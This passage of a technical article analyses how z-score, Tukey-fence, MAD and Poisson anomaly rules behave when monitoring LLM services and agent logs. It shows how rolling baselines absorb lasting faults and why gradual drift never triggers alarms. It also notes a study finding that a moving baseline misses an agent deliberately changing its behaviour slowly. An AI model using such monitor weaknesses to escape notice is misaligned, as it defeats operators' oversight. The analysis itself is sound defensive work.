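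Differences between requests explain only part of the spread in response lengths. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompt to the same model repeatedly, with the same settings, and got lengths consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution. They trained their length predictor on the median length of several answers because the length of one answer doesn't reliably predict the length of the next.

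### A lognormal example

A reading is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, and the standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, measures how widely the readings spread. The 90th percentile of a lognormal reading is 1.28σ above the median on the log scale, so we can estimate σ roughly from the table above. The time for one model call has a σ of ln(22.2 / 5.7) / 1.28 = 1.06. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for Codex's output tokens, 1.8 for response times and 3.0 for tool calls.

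Suppose a model's answers are all normal, and their lengths follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 250 tokens and a log-scale σ of 1, which is mild for this kind of data. The mean is 250 × e^(1/2) = 412 tokens and the standard deviation is 412 × √(e − 1) = 540. The quartiles are 127 and 491. Half of all answers are within 150 tokens of the median, so the MAD is 150, or 222 after the usual scaling by 1.4826.

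| Rule | Upper limit, tokens | Normal answers flagged | Limits after taking logarithms, tokens | Normal answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, k = 3 | 2,033 | 1.8% | 12 to 5,021 | 0.27% |
| Tukey fences | 1,036 | 7.8% | 17 to 3,713 | 0.7% |
| MAD, 3 MADs | 916 | 9.7% | 12 to 5,021 | 0.27% |

The MAD rule produces the most false alarms on the raw token counts, because the median and the MAD describe the middle of the readings and don't measure how far the long tail extends. Raising the threshold to 3.5 MADs only reduces the false alarm rate to 7.9%.

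The lower limits on the raw counts are all negative, so none of the three rules can flag an answer for being too short. An operator would still want to know about a fault that cuts answers off after ten tokens.

The logarithms of lognormal readings are normally distributed, so on a log scale the rules have their usual false-alarm rates and can flag answers that are too short as well as too long. Taking logarithms does not prevent masking, because the z-score rule's 10% limit, which follows from Cantelli's inequality, still applies.

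### When logarithms don't fit

If output lengths are exponentially distributed, as in most of the workloads that Xiang and colleagues studied, the z-score rule flags 1.8% of normal answers, the fences 4.8% and the MAD rule 5.9%. Taking logarithms lowers these rates to 1.2%, 2.7% and 2.3%, but it overcorrects the skew. The logarithm of an exponentially distributed length has a long tail on the low side, so nearly all of the false alarms are then short answers.

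An operator can check the lognormal fit by calculating σ from several percentiles. If the readings are lognormal, the values of σ should agree. The 25th, 90th and 99th percentiles of Codex's output tokens give 1.43, 1.27 and 1.27. The same percentiles for Claude Code give 0.96, 1.48 and 1.40, so its token counts remain skewed after taking logarithms.

Zeros are also a problem because they have no logarithm. The BurstGPT traces record a failed request as a response of zero tokens, and on average more than 5% of requests to ChatGPT's conversation service failed. Adding 1 to every length makes the logarithms possible, but the failures could then mask one another. In the example above, if 8% of requests failed, their zeros would inflate the standard deviation of the logarithms so much that each would score only 2.9. It is safer to record the failure rate as a separate reading.

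Using a separate baseline for each tool also removes some of the skew. Zhu and colleagues found that reading or editing a file mostly takes milliseconds to seconds, while handing work to another agent can take minutes. But times still varied widely within each type of tool. Claude Code's command-line tool, for example, had a median time below one second and a range from milliseconds to minutes.

### Heavy tails inflate the standard deviation

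For response times, with σ at about 1.8, the MAD rule flags 19% of normal readings and the fences flag 12%. The z-score rule flags 0.7%, fewer than when σ was 1. The standard deviation is about 20 times the MAD, because squaring the distances from the mean gives most of the weight to a few very long requests.

Suppose that 99 tool calls take a few seconds each and one legitimate software build takes an hour. The build raises the mean by 36 seconds and the standard deviation to about 360 seconds, so the z-score limit is close to 19 minutes. A call that hangs for 15 minutes raises no alarm. This isn't masking by the definition used so far, because the build is not an anomaly, but the operator still misses the fault.

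A longer baseline may not help, because output lengths may have very heavy tails. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such tails. If every answer had the same probability p of ending at each token, the share of answers longer than L tokens would be (1 − p)^L, which falls exponentially as L grows. The paper instead assumes that p varies from answer to answer, with a density close to c × p^(α − 1) for small p. Averaging (1 − p)^L over these values gives a share that falls only in proportion to L^(−α), a power law.

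If α is below 2, a power law has infinite variance, and the standard deviation of a sample tends to grow with the number of readings. The largest of n readings is roughly proportional to n^(1/α), so its square adds an amount proportional to n^(2/α − 1) to the sample variance, which increases with n. With α = 1.5, making the baseline a hundred times as long about doubles its standard deviation. Real services cap the length of an answer, which eventually stops the growth.

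Monitors often judge hourly averages instead of single requests. Averaging n readings reduces skewness, but only by a factor of √n. Skewness is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one. A single lognormal reading with σ = 1 has a skewness of 6.2, and an average of 1,000 readings has only 0.2. With σ = 1.8, a single reading has a skewness of 136, and an average of 1,000 still has 4.3, more than a single exponential reading. An hourly median would be much closer to normal.

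### Fences that allow for skew

The statisticians Mia Hubert and Ellen Vandervieren published a boxplot in 2008 that adjusts its fences to the skew of the data. It measures skew with the medcouple. For every pair of readings with x below the median m and y above it, calculate

((y − m) − (m − x)) / (y − x)

The medcouple, MC, is the median of these values. It is zero for symmetric data and positive if the high side is longer, with a maximum of 1. For data with a long high side, the fences are

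Q1 − 1.5 e^(−4MC) IQR and Q3 + 1.5 e^(3MC) IQR

When the medcouple is zero, these fences are the same as Tukey's. For the lognormal answers with σ = 1, the medcouple is about 0.40 and the fences are at roughly 16 and 2,290 tokens. They flag about 1.7% of ordinary answers, compared with 7.8% for Tukey's fences. They can also flag answers that are too short, and the operator doesn't need to know the distribution to calculate them.

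But the adjustment makes masking worse, because anomalies on one side look like skew. Suppose the ordinary readings are normally distributed and 10% of the baseline is very high anomalies. Tukey's upper fence is then 3.3 ordinary standard deviations above the ordinary mean, and the adjusted fence is about 4.4 above it. With 20% anomalies, Tukey's fence is at 4.6 and the adjusted one at about 13. The medcouple tolerates up to 25% anomalies before it breaks down completely, but the fence depends on it exponentially, so even moderate errors in it matter.

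Lin and colleagues adjust the fences for the number of readings instead. They replace Tukey's 1.5 with

kₙ = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.25 / n) / 1.35 − 0.5

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. The formula comes from Chauvenet's criterion, a nineteenth-century rule that on average rejects half a good reading per sample, whatever the sample size. For thirty readings kₙ is 1.27, which is stricter than Tukey's rule. It reaches 1.5 at 72 readings and 3 at 217,282. In the simulation where Tukey's fences wrongly flagged 355 of 50,000 normal readings, these fences flagged only one, and they found both of the outliers added to the data.

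The formula still assumes normal data. Among 50,000 clean readings from a moderately skewed distribution (chi-square with 8 degrees of freedom), Lin and colleagues' fences flagged 106 and Tukey's flagged 1,102. For a baseline of 1,000 lognormal answers with σ = 1, Lin and colleagues' fences would still flag 5.4%.

Lin and colleagues therefore also propose a version for skewed or heavy-tailed data, which fits a distribution of a known type to the readings. Its upper fence is Q3 + k″ × IQR, where

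k″ = (F⁻¹(1 − 0.25 / n) − F⁻¹(0.75)) / (F⁻¹(0.75) − F⁻¹(0.25))

and F⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the fitted distribution. This version flagged only two of the 50,000 skewed readings. It flagged none of 50,000 readings from Student's t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric with heavy tails, while Tukey's fences flagged 1,104.

These tests used clean data, and the fitting step is vulnerable to anomalies. Lin and colleagues estimate the t distribution's degrees of freedom from the sample variance S² as 2S² / (S² − 1). In their test, the estimate was 8.02 and the upper fence was 9.78. If half a percent of the readings were anomalies with a value of 20, the variance would rise from about 1.3 to 3.3 and the estimate would fall below 3. The fence would then move past 50, so the anomalies would mask themselves even though the quartiles would hardly change. Fitting the distribution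 to percentiles would avoid this.

### A measured comparison on batteries

In *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Pang, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) compared the simple rules on measured data with hand-labelled anomalies. The data come from batteries, not AI systems, but some of the readings are similarly skewed. For each charge-discharge cycle, the researchers calculated how abruptly the voltage changed relative to the capacity, and took the logarithm.

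The main comparison used one battery cell with four anomalous cycles. All three rules found the two severe anomalies and missed the two mild ones, whose readings were inside the ordinary range. The z-score and MAD rules wrongly flagged about 0.6% of normal cycles. Tukey fences wrongly flagged about 5%, far more than the 0.7% expected for normally distributed data, so the log-transformed data probably still had heavy tails.

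The results provide little evidence about masking among several anomalies, because four cycles out of several hundred are too few to cause much of it on a log scale. The effect is clearer in the raw readings. The log-scale fences correspond to about 4.5 and 32 in the original units, while the two severe anomalies are at about 33,500 and 178,000. Those two readings raise the standard deviation to 6,914 and the z-score limit to 21,077. Both are still above the limit, but the z-score rule would have missed a third anomaly at 10,000, which is hundreds of times the usual value.

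Pang and colleagues also warn that the usual constant of 1.4826 in the MAD causes many false alarms when data are not normal. They replace it with the reciprocal of the 75th percentile of the readings, standardised to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For symmetric data, multiplying the median distance by this factor gives the standard deviation, which may be why their MAD and z-score rules performed almost identically. If the operator calculates the factor from a contaminated baseline, the MAD rule loses its protection against masking.

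### Counts that are mostly zero

Suppose a classifier flags answers that may break a safety policy. Over thirty days, it flags none on twenty days, one on eight days and two on two days. The mean is 0.4 flags per day, but the median is zero. Because more than half of the readings equal the median, the median distance from the median is also zero, so the MAD rule divides by zero. A day with no flags has an undefined score of 0 / 0, and a day with a single flag has an infinite score and raises an alarm.

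In the agent sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median time that the agent spent waiting for its user was zero, because at least half of the sessions contained only one request. The wait exceeded four hours in the top tenth of sessions. The median absolute deviation (MAD) of these waits is also zero, so a MAD rule would flag every session in which the user sent a second request.

If flags arrive independently at a constant average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The MAD is then zero when the mean is below 0.69 per day, because more than half of the days have no flags. The IQR used in Tukey fences is zero only when at least three quarters of the days have no flags, which corresponds to a mean below 0.29. In the month above, Q3 is 1, so the upper fence is at 2.5 and the rule works.

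A common fix is to set a minimum value for the MAD, called a scale floor. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the floor chosen. With a mean of 0.4 flags per day, a floor of 0.5 puts the limit at 1.5, so two flags in a day raise an alarm. This happens on 6.2% of normal days, or about 22 days a year. A floor of 1 raises the limit to 3, which a normal day exceeds less than once in three years.

The operator can instead calculate an exact limit from the Poisson distribution. The probability of c or more flags in a day is 1 minus the sum of e^(−λ) λ^j / j! for j from 0 to c − 1, where λ is the mean number of flags per day. The alarm threshold is the smallest c for which this probability is acceptably low. The table shows the threshold for a cutoff of 0.135%, the share of normally distributed readings that fall more than three standard deviations above the mean.

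| Mean flags per day | Days with none | MAD rule | MAD rule with a floor of 1 | Exact Poisson limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 14% | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The floor of 1 happens to be right for a mean of 0.4, but it is too high for rarer flags. If a service averages one flag every twenty days, two on the same day are already suspicious, but the rule with the floor raises no alarm until there are four.

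When traffic varies, a binomial limit also accounts for the number of requests. If 1.1% of tool calls normally fail, it takes four failures in an hour with 40 calls, a rate of 10%, for the probability of at least that many to fall below 0.135%. In an hour with 10,000 calls, a failure rate of about 1.4% is enough, so a single limit on the failure rate would be wrong for one of the two hours.

Exact Poisson limits are also less prone to masking than the z-score rule, although both use the mean. If one of the twenty quiet days had 20 flags instead of none, the z-score threshold would rise from 3 flags to 12, but the Poisson threshold only from 4 to 6. The Poisson limit calculates the spread from the mean, so it doesn't square the anomaly's distance from the mean as the standard deviation does. An operator can reduce the effect further by estimating λ from the share of days with no flags, as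 −ln(19 / 30) = 0.46, which leaves the threshold at 4.

Exact limits assume that events are independent, which is their weak point. In one workload Xiang and colleagues examined, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, so a change at one client could produce many flags on the same day. Zhang and colleagues found that requests to small models arrive in clusters. The variance of the count per millisecond was 1.13 times the mean, whereas a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Their reported averages are never below 1, which suggests that they left out empty milliseconds and so understated the clustering. They model these counts with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for clustering.

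Even modest clustering raises the false-alarm rate. If flags average 0.4 per day with a variance of twice the mean, the probability of four or more in a day is 1.6% under a negative binomial distribution, compared with 0.08% under a Poisson. The threshold of 4 would then cause about six false alarms a year.

### A change confined to the longest runs

Some changes affect only the tail of a distribution. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Anthropic reports that nearly every percentile below the 99th was relatively stable. It suggests several possible causes for the rise, including growing trust among experienced users and more ambitious tasks. Agents stuck in loops could produce the same pattern.

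A monitor that tracks the median turn duration would miss such a change, because the median depends only on rank. The MAD doesn't change either if the lengthened turns were already further from the median than half of all turns. Adding 20 minutes to one turn in a thousand raises the mean by only 1.2 seconds. The z-score and MAD rules might flag the long turns individually, but on skewed data they also flag many ordinary turns, so a few more alarms would not stand out.

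The operator can instead count the turns that exceed a fixed duration. Suppose that 0.1% of turns normally last more than 25 minutes and that this share doubles. A service with 100,000 turns a day would see about 200 long turns instead of 100, well above the Poisson threshold of roughly 130. With 1,000 turns a day, the expected count rises from one to two and the threshold is six, so the chance of an alarm on any given day is less than 2%. Counting over thirty days raises the chance of an alarm to about 95%, but the operator has to wait a month.

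## Rolling z-scores on agent logs after a sudden change

When a fault persists, each new anomalous reading enters the rolling baseline and replaces an older, healthy one, so the alarm eventually stops even though the fault remains. How long this takes depends on the detection rule.

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, by Manish Shukla, describes Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), an agent monitor that uses rolling z-scores. AMDM is a useful case because its design is public.

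### How AMDM scores an event

AMDM reads logs of agent actions, tool calls and user feedback. It sorts about fifteen metrics into five groups, called axes: capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, human-centred interaction, and economic impact. For each new event it does the following:

1. It updates the mean and standard deviation of each metric over the last w readings, and converts the new reading to a z-score.
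2. It combines the z-scores on each axis into an axis score S. Latency, throughput and cost, for example, make up the capability score.
3. It updates a running average of each axis score, θ, by the formula new θ = λS + (1 − λ) × old θ. This is an exponentially weighted moving average, in which the weight of an old score shrinks by the same factor at every event.
4. It flags the axis if S differs from θ by more than k times the rolling standard deviation of S.
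5. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance D of the five axis scores from their usual values. This distance is a z-score for several quantities at once and allows for correlations between them. The joint alarm goes off when D² exceeds 15.09, which should happen by chance about 1% of the time.

The fifth step can detect an unusual combination, such as a jump in efficiency together with a drop in safety, even when neither change is extreme enough to be flagged alone.

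The default settings are w = 80 and λ = 0.25, but the paper gives no default for the k in step 4. Its pseudo-code updates the rolling statistics before it calculates the scores, so each reading is included in the baseline used to score it. With 80 readings, a z-score can then be at most 79 / √80 ≈ 8.8, which is high enough that it doesn't hide a single bad reading.

### What the experiments measured

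Shukla generated artificial event streams for three kinds of work: modernising software, checking data quality and drafting credit-risk memos. Each stream contained more than ten metrics. The injected anomalies were goal drift (agents departing from their specification), safety violations, negative user feedback and sudden increases in tool use. Shukla ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

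For goal drift, the results were:

| Method | Time to detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each metric | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Running averages only (steps 1–4) | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Joint distance only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

AMDM detected safety violations in 4.2 seconds and fixed limits took 11.7. With every method set to catch 95% of anomalies, AMDM had a false-positive rate of 7.5% and fixed limits had 18.6%. Results remained stable for windows of 40 to 120 readings. The text gives the time saved over fixed limits as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across anomaly types, which is inconsistent with the savings of 6.7 seconds for goal drift and 7.5 seconds for safety violations.

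Shukla also ran AMDM on two weeks of production logs from a workplace assistant. The logs contained 8,400 events, and two people had labelled the anomalies. The paper gives no separate results for these logs.

None of these experiments tests a contaminated baseline. They measure how soon the first alarm comes and how often alarms are false, but not how long an alarm lasts or whether earlier anomalies in the window delay it. Shukla recommends calibrating the monitor on a quiet period of normal operation. This helps to choose k, but the means and standard deviations keep changing afterwards, so later anomalies can still distort them.

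*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) already cites the speed results as evidence that behavioural monitors detect drift faster than static thresholds. *MI9* (2025), a proposed control system for agents, also uses sliding windows with thresholds based on past variance.

### AMDM after a lasting jump

Suppose an axis contains only one metric, the tool error rate, and k is 3. The error rate jumps enormously and stays high.

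At the first event after the jump, the z-score is 8.8. The running average θ moves a quarter of the way towards it, leaving a gap of 6.6. The rolling standard deviation of the axis score rises from about 1 to 1.4, so the gap is 4.7 standard deviations and the axis alarm goes off. At the second event, the window contains two bad readings, so the z-score can't exceed 6.2. θ moves up again, the gap falls to 3.0, and the standard deviation rises to 1.56. The gap is now 1.9 standard deviations, so the axis alarm stops after one event.

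The joint alarm may last a little longer. If the axes are uncorrelated, the jump contributes at most the square of its z-score to D². This is 18.8 at the fourth event, above the threshold of 15.09, and 14.8 at the fifth, just below it. Ordinary scatter on the other four axes could still cause a few stray alarms after that.

The workplace assistant logged about 600 events a day, or one every 2.4 minutes. At that rate, a permanent fault would set off alarms for roughly twelve minutes at most. This is enough if somebody responds to the first alarm, and the experiments measured the time to first alarm. But an operator who looks at the dashboard an hour later would see a short disturbance that appears to be over.

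### The three rules in a moving baseline

A monitor that applies one of the three simple rules directly to a reading keeps its alarm on longer than AMDM's axis alarm does. If it compares each day's reading with the previous n days, the alarm after a very large jump lasts until bad days make up 10% of the baseline for the z-score rule, 25% for Tukey fences and 50% for the MAD rule. These are the same limits as for scattered bad days.

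The baseline absorbs smaller jumps sooner. The table shows how long the alarm lasts for a very large jump and for a jump of 4 ordinary standard deviations. In both cases, the new readings vary as much around their mean as the old ones did. The shares are for large samples and a reading exactly at the new mean.

| Rule | Very large jump: share at which the alarm ends | Days of alarm, 30-day / 100-day window | Jump of 4 standard deviations: share | Days of alarm, 30-day / 100-day window |
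|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, k = 3 | 10% | 3 / 10 | 4% | 2 / 5 |
| Tukey fences | 25% | 8 / 25 | 17% | 6 / 17 |
| MAD, 3 MADs | 50% | 15 / 50 | 15% | 5 / 16 |
| MAD, 3.5 MADs | 50% | 15 / 50 | 8% | 3 / 9 |

For the z-score rule, the 4% comes from adding the ordinary scatter to the earlier formula. Once a share p of the baseline is at the new level, a reading at the new mean scores

4(1 − p) / √(1 + 16p(1 − p))

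which falls to 3 at p = 4.1%.

Actual readings scatter, so the chance of an alarm falls gradually over several days. On the first day after the jump, it is 90% for the fences, 84% for the z-score rule and the MAD rule at 3, and 69% for the MAD rule at 3.5. On the eleventh day, with a 100-day window, it is 76% for the fences, 67% for the MAD rule at 3, 44% for the MAD rule at 3.5, and 14% for the z-score rule.

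For a jump of this size, the IQR rule does slightly better than the MAD rule because its limit is tighter on clean data. If the fences are widened to 1.72 IQRs to make the two rules equally strict, the alarm in the 100-day window lasts 14 days instead of 17, two fewer than with the MAD rule. Choosing between 3 and 3.5 MADs matters more than choosing between fences and MADs.

The MAD rule's higher breakdown point makes its alarm last longer than the fences' alarm only for larger jumps. Alarms from the fences and the MAD rule at 3 last equally long for a jump of about 4.4 standard deviations. For a jump of 6, the alarm in a 100-day window lasts 8 days with the z-score rule, 24 with the fences and 30 with the MAD rule.

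### When the new level becomes normal

Once more than half of the window is at the new level, the MAD rule flags a return to the old level as an anomaly. The same swamping occurs with sixteen bad days in the constructed month.

Suppose the faulty filter from that example keeps the refusal rate at 6% for twenty days after a healthy month, until an engineer repairs it. With a thirty-day window, the MAD rule raises an alarm on the first fifteen days of the fault and is silent on the last five. On the day of the repair, the window contains twenty bad days and ten healthy ones, so the healthy refusal rate of 2% sets off an alarm, which lasts fifteen days. For the first ten of those fifteen days, each new healthy day only replaces an old healthy day, so the number of bad days in the window doesn't fall.

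The z-score rule and the fences raise no alarm after this repair, because healthy days still make up a third of the window. The fences would flag the return to normal only if bad days filled more than three quarters of the window, and the z-score rule only if they filled more than nine tenths. During the fault, however, the z-score rule misses seventeen of the twenty bad days and the fences miss twelve.

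In *Anomaly detection using dynamic thresholds and two-year-long alerts in Cloud Monitoring* (2026), Yanco and Koss describe a similar false alarm in Google Cloud's monitoring service. Their example rule compares traffic with its level 24 hours earlier, so if traffic drops today and recovers tomorrow, the recovery looks like a huge spike. They advise watching for either rises or drops in a given metric, but not both. A refusal-rate monitor that only looks for rises would avoid the fifteen days of false alarms after the repair, but it would still raise no alarm on the last five days of the fault.

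An alarm on recovery isn't always useless. If nobody noticed the original fault, it is a second chance to find out that something changed.

### Moving baselines in commercial tools

A baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, according to AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*. The guidance recommends collecting two to four weeks of readings first, then updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents that are still changing a lot and monthly or less often for stable ones. But with one reading per day and a seven-day window, a z-score rule would raise an alarm on only the first day of a lasting jump. AWS recommends its own machine-learned limits instead of a z-score, so this result doesn't apply to its product.

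Yanco and Koss suggest a z-score rule that compares the last five minutes with the mean and standard deviation of the past week, usually with a threshold of 3. Under this rule, the alarm for a severe fault ends once faulty readings fill about ten per cent of the week, which takes about 17 hours. If the fault begins at six on a Friday evening, the alarm ends at around eleven on Saturday morning. If the jump is only 4 standard deviations, it ends at around one that morning.

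Their example for AI costs uses a ratio. The alarm goes off when token use over the last ten minutes is more than 25 times the weekly average, as might happen after someone leaks an API key. This rule has no standard deviation to inflate, but the average itself rises. If use jumps to R times its old level and stays there for a share p of the week, the weekly average becomes 1 + p(R − 1) times the old one. With a threshold of f times the average, the alarm ends when

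p = (R / f − 1) / (R − 1)

For very large R this approaches 1 / f, which is 4% of the week, or just under seven hours. A hundredfold increase would keep the alarm on for about five hours. The alarm's duration would matter if it only sent an email, but it hardly matters in Yanco and Koss's design, where the first alarm automatically cuts the token quota to zero.

A rule with a smaller ratio keeps flagging a change for much longer. Yanco and Koss also give a rule that flags anything above 1.3 times the weekly average. If a reading doubles, this rule keeps flagging it for 54% of the week, or nearly four days. However, it doesn't account for how noisy the reading normally is, so it suits only fairly steady readings.

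The monitoring company Datadog offers a basic detector that uses rolling quantiles and adjusts quickly to new conditions. Its detectors for seasonal metrics can use up to six weeks of history so that recent abnormal behaviour doesn't get too much weight. A longer window delays masking in proportion to its length but also prolongs the alarms after a harmless change.

### Evidence from deployed models

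No published test appears to compare the z-score rule, Tukey fences and the MAD rule on logs of deployed language models or agents, though there are several partial substitutes.

The largest study on live services is by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. For more than four months, they sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) and recorded the log probabilities of the answer's first token. Each hour they compared the average over the latest 24 answers with the average over the 24 before. They reported a change when the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean of 100 such differences. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

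The score could never reach the threshold of 12 if the 100 differences included the one being judged, because its maximum would be 99 / √100 = 9.9. The threshold is still hard to reach if that difference is left out, because after a sudden change the difference climbs for 24 hours as new answers replace old ones in the later group, and every step of the climb enters the rolling baseline. Even with no ordinary noise, the score is at most 13.3 in the third hour and 10.6 in the fourth, so it can reach 12 only in the first three hours. By the third hour the difference has reached only an eighth of its final size, so the final difference would have to be at least 8 for the rule to report anything, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a factor of about 3,000 on average. The rule did report 37 changes, so the baseline in the actual code probably ends some time before the current hour.

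Chauvin and colleagues had no record of the true changes, and none of the providers they asked confirmed any. Their results therefore can't be used to count the changes that the running baseline hid.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) used a fixed reference instead. It collected 50 answers per prompt at the start, then compared three new answers a day with them for 23 days on 53 endpoints. It counted a change as persistent only if the distance from the reference stayed low for at least four days and then high for an equal period, and it found persistent changes on eight endpoints. A test for persistence needs a fixed reference. The z-score rule with a thirty-day window would flag even an enormous jump for only three days, so it could not meet the four-day requirement.

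A simulation gives weaker support for the same point. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compared a simulated agent's tool use with its rolling history over 30 steps. As the agent moved towards riskier tools, the anomaly score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 within 38 steps. Fernandez attributes the fall to the reference adapting. A score based on a frozen reference kept rising. The simulation used one random seed, so part of the fall may be noise, and the agent changed gradually rather than suddenly.

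### Comparisons of other detectors

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the closest direct comparison of detectors on AI evaluation data. It covers products in which one language model, the judge, scores another's answers. Because the judge can also change, Li had it repeatedly rescore 200 items with fixed human labels and tested three detectors on the gap between its scores and the labels, with 60 runs per condition.

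The first detector, which Li calls the industry default, was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at every new score with a 5% significance level. The second, Page–Hinkley, adds up small deviations until they pass a threshold. The third, an e-process, works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and raises an alarm when the winnings grow too large to be luck. The table shows Li's results on ratings of assistant answers.

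| Detector | False alarms without any change | Detection of a real model update |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% of runs | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% |
| e-process | 3% | 97% |

We can learn little about the z-test's sensitivity from its 73% detection rate. The test had already raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 runs, and the other 44 runs are 73% of the total, the same as the detection rate. The test also had the same detection rate for two other changes of different sizes.

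These false alarms come from repeated testing, not masking. Li's z-test compares the rolling window with a fixed baseline, so the change can't affect the baseline. But a 5% test has a threshold of only 1.96 standard deviations, and a monitor that repeats the test hundreds of times will almost certainly exceed it by chance. Li did not test Tukey fences or the MAD rule.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that thresholds may not transfer between models. Its detectors, developed on GPT-4o-mini, ran unchanged on conversations with two other models. A cumulative-sum detector caught the scheduled change in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold rule caught it in 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations without a change. The study's monitor also could not raise an alarm before turn 40,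 although the first change came at turn 34.

The simple rules have been compared side by side only on other kinds of data. Pang and colleagues compared them on battery data, and *Complexity concentration as a god-class and god-method detector* (2026) compared such rules on source code, looking for overly complex files. The MAD rule at 3.5 flagged 10.6% of Java files and the skew-adjusted boxplot flagged 2.1%, but the rules that flagged fewer files also found fewer of the bad ones. In a test on AI logs, it would be just as hard to tell whether a rule detected anomalies better or simply flagged more, unless all three rules were first set to the same false-alarm rate.

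Some monitors avoid the moving baseline by comparing machines with one another. *SCOUT* (2026), a tool for finding faulty hardware during the training of language models, uses the median and the MAD to compare each processor's timings with those of its peers at the same moment. A processor that stays slow for a month remains an outlier throughout, because its own past isn't part of the baseline. The method works only while slow processors are a minority, and by design it doesn't flag a slowdown that affects all of them equally. An operator who runs the same agent on many servers could compare their error rates this way, but would miss a bad model update that reached every server at once.

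The data for a direct test may already exist. Shukla says the code and the anonymised logs of the workplace assistant are public, and the logs include labelled anomalies. Someone could run all three rules on these logs with the same window and false-alarm rate, and record when each alarm starts and how long it lasts.

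## Agents whose behaviour changes gradually

With a moving baseline, a large sudden jump triggers at least a short alarm, but a gradual change may never trigger one. Suppose an agent's refusal rate rises by a hundredth of a percentage point a day, perhaps because its memory is filling up or its operator keeps adding instructions. Each day's rate is close to the rates of the previous thirty days, but after a hundred days the refusal rate has risen from 2% to 3%.

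### Why the slope cancels out

Take a reading that rises by the same amount a every day, with no scatter, and a baseline made of the previous n readings. The baseline's mean is the value at the middle of the window, so the new reading lies a(n + 1) / 2 above it. The standard deviation of n equally spaced readings is a√(n(n + 1) / 12). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

z = √(3(n + 1) / n)

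and a has cancelled out. The score is 1.82 for a window of ten readings, 1.76 for thirty and √3 = 1.73 for a very long window. No slope, however steep, brings it to 3.

The quartiles and the median behave the same way. In a long window, Q1 and Q3 lie a quarter of the window's total climb below and above the middle, so the IQR is half the climb. The upper Tukey fence, at Q3 + 1.5 IQR, is one full climb above the middle. The new reading is half a climb above the middle, halfway to the fence. Half of the readings lie within a quarter of the climb from the median, so the MAD is a quarter of the climb and the new reading scores 0.5 / (1.4826 × 0.25) = 1.35 under the MAD rule.

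The MAD rule thus leaves even more room below its threshold than the z-score rule. Its breakdown point of 50% does not help, because it assumes a baseline in which most readings are healthy and a minority are anomalous. A climb has no healthy majority, since every reading is slightly higher than the last, and the middle half of the window is stretched in the same proportion as the rest.

These scores apply once the whole window lies inside the climb. Before that, the rules can catch a steep climb. If 30 identical readings precede a climb without scatter, the z-score rule flags the first 10 days of the climb, Tukey fences flag the first 13 and the MAD rule flags the first 18. But a gentle climb can stay within the ordinary scatter until it fills the window.

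Scatter can also cause an alarm by chance later on. If the climb across a long window amounts to 2D ordinary standard deviations, the z-score limit lies

3√(1 + D² / 3) − D

ordinary standard deviations above the level expected for the next reading. This gap is smallest, at 2.45, when the climb across the window is also 2.45 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm is then 0.7% per reading, compared with 0.13% for a high reading on flat data. A steeper climb lowers the chance again, and if the climb across the window exceeds six standard deviations, a high reading is less likely to raise an alarm than if nothing were changing.

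### Fixed limits on agents that learn

A fixed baseline avoids the problem but treats every lasting change as a fault. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates this with five simulated agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents answered 50 questions from their own memories. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the other ten had answers that changed from time to time. At every step, each agent asked another agent five questions and could store the replies. The task required agents to update their stored answers, since those that never did soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, which is chance level.

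Helm and colleagues monitored the group by comparing the agents' answers across time and condensing the differences into one number per step. They set limits at 2 and 3 standard deviations from the baseline mean and tried two baselines. With the baseline fixed at steps 100 to 300, later readings drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only adapting to changes in their environment. With a moving baseline of the preceding 200 steps, the readings stayed mostly within the limits.

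The lack of alerts under the moving baseline is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. In a window of 200 readings, no steady climb or decline can score above 1.74, so the limits would have followed the agents just as smoothly if the agents had been learning wrong answers. Helm and colleagues also show that a moving baseline can miss an agent that deliberately changes its behaviour slowly, and they conjecture that any monitor that allows for legitimate learning has a similar weakness.

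Their comparison of the two baselines shows a single simulated run and gives no false-alarm rates. An operator could not use the method live in this form either, because the number for each step also depends on answers given at later steps.

### Thresholds that outlive their data

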